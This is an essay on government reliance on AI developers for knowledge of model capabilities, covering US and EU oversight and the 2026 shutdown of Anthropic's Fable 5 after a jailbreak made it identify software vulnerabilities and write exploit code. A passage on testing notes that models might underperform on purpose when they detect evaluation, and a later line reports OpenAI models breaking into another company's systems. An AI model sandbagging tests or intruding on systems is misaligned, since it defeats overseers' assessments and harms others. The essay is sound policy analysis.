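# Why governments depend on AI developers to know what AI models can do, and why AI is harder to inspect than nuclear material

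## What a regulator needs to know about an AI model, and who knows it

A government that wants to regulate a new AI model has to ask what the model can do, and how anyone outside the company that made it would know. With most products, officials can infer much of what the product can do from its purpose. A kettle is made to boil water, and a safety official can work out from there what to test. Officials have no such starting point with a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task and which nobody builds or sells for one stated use. The same model can draft letters, write software and answer questions about chemistry. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini models. Their makers are frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability.

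"Capability" here means what someone can get a model to do with suitable prompts, tools and effort, whether or not the model usually does it. A model that refuses to help with a break-in may still be able to carry one out, and a regulator worried about misuse needs to know whether it can.

A case from December 2026 shows how such knowledge reaches a government. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government and consulted it on what to publish and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Economists call this situation an information asymmetry, meaning that the regulated party knows things that the regulator needs to know and cannot easily find out. As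 far as outsiders can tell, this case went well because the companies tested their models, found something and reported it.

### From training to release

Training has two stages, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge body of text, usually by predicting the next word or piece of a word. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the developer rewards good answers to teach the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. The developer knows what data and how much training compute (the number of arithmetic operations) it used, and it can track the "loss", a score for how badly the model predicts text. Outsiders see little of this. Companies used to publish compute and design details alongside large models, but OpenAI withheld them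 for GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety, as Mulani and Whittlestone noted at the time in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how companies usually test a model. Staff list the ways it could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for those harms, and try to get the model to perform them. If it succeeds, the company holds back release or further training until it has dealt with the risk. For biological weapons, the industry body Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes a test in which novices work through a simulation of the core steps of an attack, with and without a model, to measure how much the model raises their success rate.

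The developer sees every result, including those from tests it abandoned. The public gets a system card, a report that the developer writes about its own model. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Readers of a system card see the developer's conclusions and whatever evidence it chose to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that such public information seldom reveals the precise test conditions, or whether the developer softened or left out bad results.

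Before release, the developer adds model protections, which stop the model from helping with certain requests. (Companies call them safeguards, a word that has a different and older meaning in nuclear inspection.) For example, Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes two versions of the same underlying model. When a Fable user asks about certain sensitive topics, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, which Anthropic said happens in under 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic gave Mythos, which has the protections lifted in some areas, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company kept this split in its November models, and organisations in security or biomedical research can now apply for the less restricted version, while everyone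 else gets only the protected one.

A developer may use a model inside the company before releasing it, a practice known as internal deployment. Once customers start using the model, the developer also has logs of their requests and the model's responses, while an outsider has only the record of their own conversations.

### What outsiders can learn from a public model

Anyone with an account can test a released model, and people learn a lot by doing so. For example, the research group Epoch AI combines released models' results on many benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, into a single index, and it doesn't need frontier developers' permission to do this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on this index rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before.

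Outsiders can sometimes work out how a product is built, too. When Fable 5 returned to service in July 2026 after a period offline, many users thought it had become less able. The software blogger paddo reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that an outside testing firm found the cause in only a day. The model had not changed, but a filter was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had announced the diversion in June, which gave the firm a good clue.

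The same episode shows how a test of the public version can mislead. According to paddo, Anthropic was publishing the gap between the two versions by September, and Fable 5.1's cyber protections lowered its Terminal-Bench score by 5.1 points on tasks that had nothing to do with cyberattacks. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of work at a computer's command line. A low score in an outside test could therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, that the protections blocked it, or that the tester did a poor job of elicitation (drawing out a model's full ability).

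Researchers classify a tester's access by how much of the system the tester can see. Brundage and colleagues call access "black-box" when a tester can only send questions and read answers, which is how most outside testing works today. A tester with "gray-box" access also sees some of the model's workings, such as its intermediate reasoning. "White-box" access covers everything, including the training data and the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone can copy and examine the model, but the three companies named above keep the weights of their strongest models private. Even skilled outsiders cannot test a model that its developer has not released.

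### Three kinds of ignorance

A regulator can lack knowledge in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

In the simplest case, the developer knows a fact and has not disclosed it to the regulator. One example is training compute, which several laws use as a threshold. On 4 December 2026 the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's figures, and that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the remarks in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) and added that developers usually keep such numbers secret for competitive reasons. Anthropic already had the figures, so publishing them was enough to correct the outside estimates.

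It corrected them only partly. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) took the statement to cover Anthropic's frontier models in general. Another reader replied that the strongest models could have used more, because the statement covered only "most" of a year's models. A regulator that could demand a figure for each model would not have to interpret a company's wording.

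Facts that developers keep private can also matter a good deal. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The fitted trend bends in February, so the public learned of a sharp change in the pace of AI development about nine months late. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz, 2026), which is one argument for reporting to a government confidentially instead. Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a voluntary scheme of this kind for the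 United Kingdom in 2023. Developers would report on compute and on every evaluation, ideally starting at least a month before training. They thought early access to the finished model would be a useful addition to these reports but could not replace them. Reports would give officials the results of tests they could not run themselves and facts that nobody can learn by using a model, and some of this would arrive before training ended.

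Facts that a developer reports still need checking. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about AI speeding up AI research, and found that this part did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other criticisms, METR thought a staff survey cited by Anthropic was weak evidence because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. Few outsiders could have made that criticism in detail, because METR had seen material that the public had not. Its updated review lists this material, which includes the survey questions, an internal review and five passages that Anthropic cut from the published version.

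Conduct that a regulator cannot observe is a harder problem. A regulator may want to know whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether managers pressed a safety team to sign off early to meet a launch date, or who supervises the AI agents that work on the company's own systems. In the cryptography case, both companies said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models, but the public has to take that on trust. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* opens with the admission that the world cannot see inside these companies. The company offers three measures of its own conduct: how much of its AI research AI performs, how well staff oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute. It also plans to place outside evaluators in its offices. I think the plan matters more than the numbers,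 as it would in any such scheme, because someone has to check a company's account of its own behaviour.

Even a reviewer with inside access may not be able to share what they see. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the reviewers share their main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR added that much of this evidence could plausibly be read in more than one way, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

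The last kind of ignorance concerns capabilities that nobody has discovered yet. A model's abilities emerge in training instead of being programmed one by one, so, as Barnett and Thiergart put it, developers do not know what their systems can do until they test them, "and sometimes not even then". *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) calls this the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more compute and data, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have seemed to arrive suddenly (researchers dispute how sudden the jumps are). There are also far too many possible tasks for anyone to test them all.

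Disclosure cannot solve this problem, as the cryptography case shows. Suppose a law had required both companies to hand over everything they knew on the day before they began testing, including the data, the compute, the design and the loss curve. Even if they had complied fully, the disclosure would have contained nothing about these weaknesses, because nobody had found them yet. Once the researchers had their results, a phone call was enough to inform the government.

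Even testing may not reveal everything a model can do. Anderljung and colleagues note that users discovered, after language models had been released, that asking a model to reason step by step made it much better at solving problems. An honest tester who had not thought of this would have scored the model too low. Barnett and Thiergart write that a reassuring result assumes the testers thought of every serious threat, chose good proxy tasks, and drew out the model's full ability. The last assumption can fail if a model underperforms on purpose, which is one reason researchers worry about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions where the danger is human misuse, but they see no way at present to do so for models acting on their own.

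A duty to report could make this ignorance worse. Mulani and Whittlestone warn that a company that must hand over its test results has a reason not to run the tests most likely to reveal problems. They suggest that the government give companies assurances about how it will use the information.

### Ways of checking

Governments and companies use several words for checking a product, often loosely. These words differ in who takes the measurement, what they compare it with, and whether they have a right to enter the premises.

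| Form of check | Who measures | Against what standard | Right of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation: a test of what a model can do, or how it behaves, under set conditions | Anyone with access to the model, including its developer | None required | None; the tester uses the public version or whatever the developer provides |
| Audit: an independent check of a company's claims and practices | An outside auditor, who may also rely on the company's records | A written standard, or the company's own claims | Access to non-public information, on terms set by contract or law |
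| Inspection: an on-site check by an authority | The authority, making its own measurements | A legal duty or a formal declaration | Yes |
| Self-certification: the maker declares that its product meets the rules | The maker | Published rules | None needed before sale; the regulator checks afterwards |
| Approval before sale: the maker may not sell until the regulator agrees | Usually the maker, with the regulator judging the evidence | Legal requirements for the product | Varies; the regulator's main power is to refuse |

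The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy uses "evaluation" to mean the whole process of measurement, including the questions, the test conditions and the grading method. Changing any of these can change the score. A good audit includes both evaluation and verification, which Brundage and colleagues treat as separate tasks. Verification means confirming that a particular claim, such as a compute figure, is true.

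Government testing of AI models before release has so far mostly been evaluation, which is useful but falls well short of inspection. Brundage and colleagues credit the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026) with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before launch. They also observe that when outsiders assess a model using non-public information, the developer has substantial influence over when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors may publish.

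A legal right to enter a developer's offices would help regulators a great deal in learning facts the developer hasn't disclosed and observing its conduct. It would help less with capabilities that no one has discovered, because an inspector with full powers would still have to decide which tests to run on the model and what result would count as a failure.

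## The United States: the 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

In June 2026 the US government forced a frontier developer to withdraw already released models for the first time. Officials had no right to inspect the company, Anthropic, and no published standard that its models had failed. They acted mainly on a report from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Ten days earlier President Trump had signed an executive order that offered developers a voluntary way to inform the government about such models before release.

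### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409 responded to a fear about hacking. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* explains that the newest models, most famously Anthropic's Mythos, can find unknown flaws in widely used software faster than defenders can fix them. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".

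Agencies also had to design a framework with developers. A developer that joins can ask whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. If the model does, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it. Officials then help choose those partners. Section 3 states that the order authorises no mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model, so officials who disliked a test result could not use the order to block a release and could only try to persuade the developer. The benchmark covers only hacking, although developers also test whether their models can help with biological weapons.

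An earlier draft set the period at 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing in May and told reporters that nothing should get in the way of the American lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases.

The Congressional Research Service, which does research for Congress, warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new money.

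### From release to shutdown

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, the government's information about the models came from the developer and from some joint testing. Anthropic had told officials the planned date several times and they had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the weeks before launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms also helped the company attack Fable's protections, for thousands of hours in total. None found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that defeats its protections across a wide range of tasks. Anthropic had warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks probably existed.

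Some officials wanted controls before anyone had reported a jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) retells a Washington Post account of a dispute over who could use Mythos. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

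Then Amazon's researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its protections should have stopped it from discussing. In one case the model wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem during a call on another subject with White House officials, who referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

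*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) found it unclear whether the government had asked Amazon for this test, though one unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked the company for feedback. If the government did request the test, Amazon was acting as a kind of contractor. Otherwise, officials learned of the problem because two people happened to be on the phone. According to the Korean outlet Digital Today, the NSA reviewed Amazon's findings before the government acted, and officials judged them sufficient. But the NSA was reviewing another company's work, and it finished within about a day.

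The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. Officials told reporters that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate and used export controls as a last resort. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source on the company's side described a 1 p.m. call in which Anthropic was given 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Amodei argued in the calls that Amazon had found a narrow bypass, and Bessent replied that this was the wrong decision.

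At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get government approval before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) cites Reuters, which saw the letter, as reporting that officials feared intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models. Under US export rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

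### What nobody outside could check

The government did not publish the directive, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often used such letters to stop shipments of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but never for anything as broad as a ban on every foreign user of a product. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the directive stood on "very shaky legal ground", partly because Congress had not written these powers for publicly available AI systems used over the internet.

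Outsiders therefore had to piece the case together from Anthropic's statements, unnamed officials and two news agencies that had seen the letter. They could not assess some of what they heard. The news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but it could not establish what they based this on. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with the company.

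Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it gave the tasks from Amazon's report to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the weakest it named, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. These results suggest that Amazon's technique gave attackers only what was already widely available.

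Anthropic had a large financial stake in that conclusion, but the comparison is easy to repeat because anyone can use most of these models. Other testers did not have Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, did see it and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. Moussouris thought the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders ask every day. But Anthropic had shown Moussouris the report, and the opinion of one expert chosen by an interested party is a weak substitute for publishing it.

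Even if Anthropic's comparison was right, it may not have addressed the officials' concern. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* accepts that the capabilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge, but reports that officials took them as a sign that more serious jailbreaks would follow. Anthropic had measured what this bypass gave an attacker, while the officials were worried about what the next one might unlock in a model far better at hacking than its rivals. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set.

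There was no agreed measure that could have settled this. Anthropic later pointed out that developers have no common way to rate how serious a jailbreak is, and governments have no standard for when to act on one. The company has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must add, and how easily others could find it. Publishing the directive would have let independent experts check the facts, but they would still have had to argue about how much risk was too much. It would also help if someone other than the companies selling the models wrote the scale.

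### How the controls came off

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by the following Tuesday the talks had stalled. The government first eased the order on 26 June, when it let a group of US organisations resume using Mythos 5, the version with fewer protections. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Fable 5, the public version that Amazon had tested, stayed offline.

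During these two weeks, most of the technical information still came from companies. Anthropic and Amazon reviewed the report and evidence with officials, and Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests than before.

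The government's own test findings first became public at this stage, through Anthropic. The company wrote that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had tested both the old and the new protections and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did rate the old protections that highly, the case for an emergency shutdown looks weaker. But a reader would want to see the test results before relying on this, because the company whose protections were tested reported the findings.

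The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June in a letter from Lutnick, which Reuters saw, and Fable 5 came back online the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

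Anthropic also promised the government more access than it had before. When a model significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, designated agencies can test both the model and its protections before broad release. The company will lend staff to work with the government's testers and will supply computing power. This should narrow the gap between what the government and the developer know, although the testers will be relying on the developer's staff and computers.

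Lutnick wrote publicly that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The June order provides for no such approval. One person familiar with the matter called the result a "de-facto licensing regime", and an administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would now have to go through the government first. In practice, export controls gave officials the power to stop a release, which the June order had denied them.

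### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

Before the Fable dispute was over, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners and postponed the public launch at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." The restriction lasted two weeks, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). That was shorter than the 30 days in the order, but De Mooy, a consultant on AI policy, points out that nobody had defined when the period starts, what justifies an extension, or what happens when it ends.

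The framework was due at the start of August. By then, the White House had said it would keep the framework secret, and about 100 organisations had early access to restricted models under criteria that officials had not published. Early access gives these organisations a head start in fixing their own software, and a smaller firm that is left out has no way to find out why.

If the government published its hacking tests, attackers would know what to practise and developers would know what to train for. De Mooy accepts this reason for secrecy and proposes making the threshold for review public while keeping the testing method secret. For decades, the US has published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds above which a company needs an export licence, while keeping its methods for assessing the technology classified. Officials could likewise announce which kinds of hacking ability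 trigger a review, and report each year how many models they reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the outcomes were.

The analogy is only partly convincing. Everyone who counts the bits in an encryption key gets the same number. Training compute is the nearest equivalent for AI, but De Mooy herself treats it only as a first screen, because developers can make a model much better with methods that use little compute. A threshold such as "can break into a defended network unaided" describes the danger better, but the result depends on who runs the test and how hard they try. No such measurement problem prevents officials from publishing yearly totals.

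### The government's own testers

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. Lutnick re-established it under the new name in June 2025, and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses the president's preferred term for AI. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its job as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for any public account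 of the tests.

The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The AP calls it "tiny" and reports that staff have left. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million, which it also considers far less than the centre's tasks require. This is probably the simplest gap in the American system to close. More money has support in both parties. In July the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew exactly what the centre would need. The panel's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, would have voted for it, FedScoop reports.

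Its leadership has also been unstable. The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then, the head of NIST has also served as acting director. Fall's departure became public less than two weeks before the new framework was due.

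Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, and without published results, outsiders would struggle to tell which effect was larger.

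In June the administration told the centre to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the executive order. The Wall Street Journal revealed this on 9 June, the day Fable came out, in a story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected within weeks in a letter to the White House (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He asked it to let the centre publish as much as possible, because other researchers build on its findings and its reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

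The AP exaggerated when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST's list of publications includes work after June on two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, a joint study with the British institute, and guidance on responding to incidents. The centre had been known for its reports on Chinese models, including earlier ones on DeepSeek and Kimi.

*CAISI's Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (2026)* shows that the centre can test a model without asking the developer for access when the weights are public. Z.ai published the weights on 16 June. CAISI downloaded them, ran the model on its own cloud servers and first reproduced some of the company's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but well behind the best American models. On a test of turning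 known browser flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 completed 21% of the possible steps, against 57% for an early version of Mythos. In a separate check of its protections, GLM-5.2 never refused any of the ten attack-building tasks.

CAISI's results also contradicted Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI had written and kept private so that no model could have trained on the answers. The public has no comparable government report for checking American developers' claims about Fable 5 or GPT-5.6.

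Open weights did not remove every difficulty. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, a small example of how elicitation affects results. CAISI ran the American models in the comparison with some protections switched off so that refusals would not hide what they could do. The public versions keep those protections on, so CAISI must have needed the companies' cooperation for this part. The report came out on 17 July, a month after the weights. By then anyone could have downloaded the weights, and no government order could have recalled those copies.

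### The argument over voluntary testing

Supporters' first argument for the voluntary approach is speed. "In the AI race, every day counts," Sacks wrote, adding that the government would review only models that are a real step up in hacking ability, not routine updates. By CAISI's figures, GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of an American model released about four months earlier. A 90-day wait could have used up most of such a lead. A 30-day wait would use up about a quarter of it, or none if the company does its own final checks in the meantime.

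They also argue that the government needs the companies' expertise. Developers know how to get the most out of their own models, and they may share more with officials they trust. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes the order as an "early look" at powerful models that creates no licensing regime. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the June directive could discourage companies from being open with the government. Anthropic had given notice of its release and admitted that jailbreaks were likely, but it still lost its product for 19 days. A rival's lawyers might well advise it to disclose less.

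However, "voluntary" describes the arrangement less well than it did on 2 June, because every developer now knows from the Fable shutdown that the Commerce Department can take a model off the market in an evening. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, who opposes heavy regulation, noted on the day of the signing that a developer can decline to hand over its model but cannot refuse the label of covered frontier model or contest the secret test behind it. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden find no penalty for staying out, but think that a company that does so might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts.

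Free-market critics saw that as the main danger. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute blamed Anthropic for inviting controls, but called the directive "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI", as quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, could not tell whether the directive was aimed at one disliked company or came from extreme caution about security. It was natural to suspect that Anthropic was being targeted, since the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk earlier that year in a dispute over military use. Sacks denied any connection, but publishing the directive with its reasons would have answered the suspicion better.

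Critics who want more regulation drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat wrote that the June order "drew the right map" but "stopped at the trailhead", because it bound nobody. Two days before the models went offline, Amodei had called for mandatory tests by qualified third parties, covering biological weapons and loss of control as well as hacking. In objecting to the directive, Anthropic said the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by law, with clear rules and technical evidence. Leading companies signed the White House Accord in September. It calls for outside auditors but, like the June order, is voluntary.

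Both camps object to officials deciding in secret, case by case. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a remedy that does not depend on which camp is right. Its author, Mingyan (Iris) Liu, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu would have federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently. These centres already have secure facilities and staff, and they take no money from the companies whose models they would judge.

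Such assessors could work on classified tests without waiting for Congress to settle the licensing question. They would still need sound methods, and the government is only now drafting some of them. On 24 November the centre published NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which introduces draft guidance on measuring how much AI increases what people can do. The public has until 22 February 2027 to comment.

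## The European Union: legal powers, a small staff and late access

European officials have a legal right to much of what American officials had to negotiate for in June 2026. Under the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand a developer's documents, test its models and make it take a model off the market. The Commission's AI Office does this work. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but they had a year to adapt before the Commission could enforce those duties, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into another company's systems.

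### What the law allows

Developers do not need the Commission's approval to sell a model in the EU. They test their own models, document the results and notify the Commission of the most powerful ones, which the law identifies mainly by training compute. The Commission has the legal power to check this work.

*Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, allows officials to ask a developer for the documents it has to keep, or for any other information they need to judge whether it is complying. Officials must give a purpose and a deadline, and must "specify what information is required".

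Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the documents were not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The office must first consult a board of national representatives. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the office an alert. The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests and may require access to the model, including its source code.

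The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) lets officials ask for a model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and a way to inspect and change the system's state while they use it. They may also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and they can make the developer switch off its logs so that it cannot see which tests they run. Few outside testers get anything close to this much access. However, none of these rules gives officials a general right to enter a developer's offices and look around, so the power is not inspection in the strict sense.

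If the results are bad, the Commission can use *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act to request that the developer reduce the risk, restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. If the company offers to fix the problem itself, the Commission can make that offer binding. Under *Article 101*, a company that ignores a request, refuses access to a model or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently and give it at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

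In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It needs at least preliminary evidence that the developer broke the Act, whereas American officials took Fable 5 offline without alleging that Anthropic had broken any rule. The evidence requirement protects companies from arbitrary orders, but it also means the Commission could not use its emergency power against a developer that had followed every rule and still built something dangerous.

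The Commission could then use its ordinary powers. It can require a company to reduce a risk only after its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Like the Americans, it has no agreed standard for when to act.

### The people available

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. Two months later, the New York Times reported that the AI safety unit had about 40 people and that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement, according to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

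By then the AI Office had sent formal questions to more than 30 developers (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026), roughly one for each member of the unit. The developers also bring out new models quickly. Anthropic alone released three versions of Mythos between June and November, while CAISI needed a month to report on one model, GLM-5.2. A unit of this size can examine only a few models closely. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase the unit's staff to 160 by 2030 (AI Founders, *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*, 2026).

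Outside experts could fill part of the gap. The Commission can recruit them through an open call, keep a standing list, or appoint members of its scientific panel directly. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contract the expert has had with an AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but people often learn to test frontier models by working with the companies that make them, so the Commission may sometimes have to choose between an experienced tester and an independent one.

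### Why access to Mythos 5 took three months

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts the delay from June, when Anthropic gave the model to selected partners. Other reports give the delay as five months, apparently counting from April, when Anthropic unveiled the first Mythos model.

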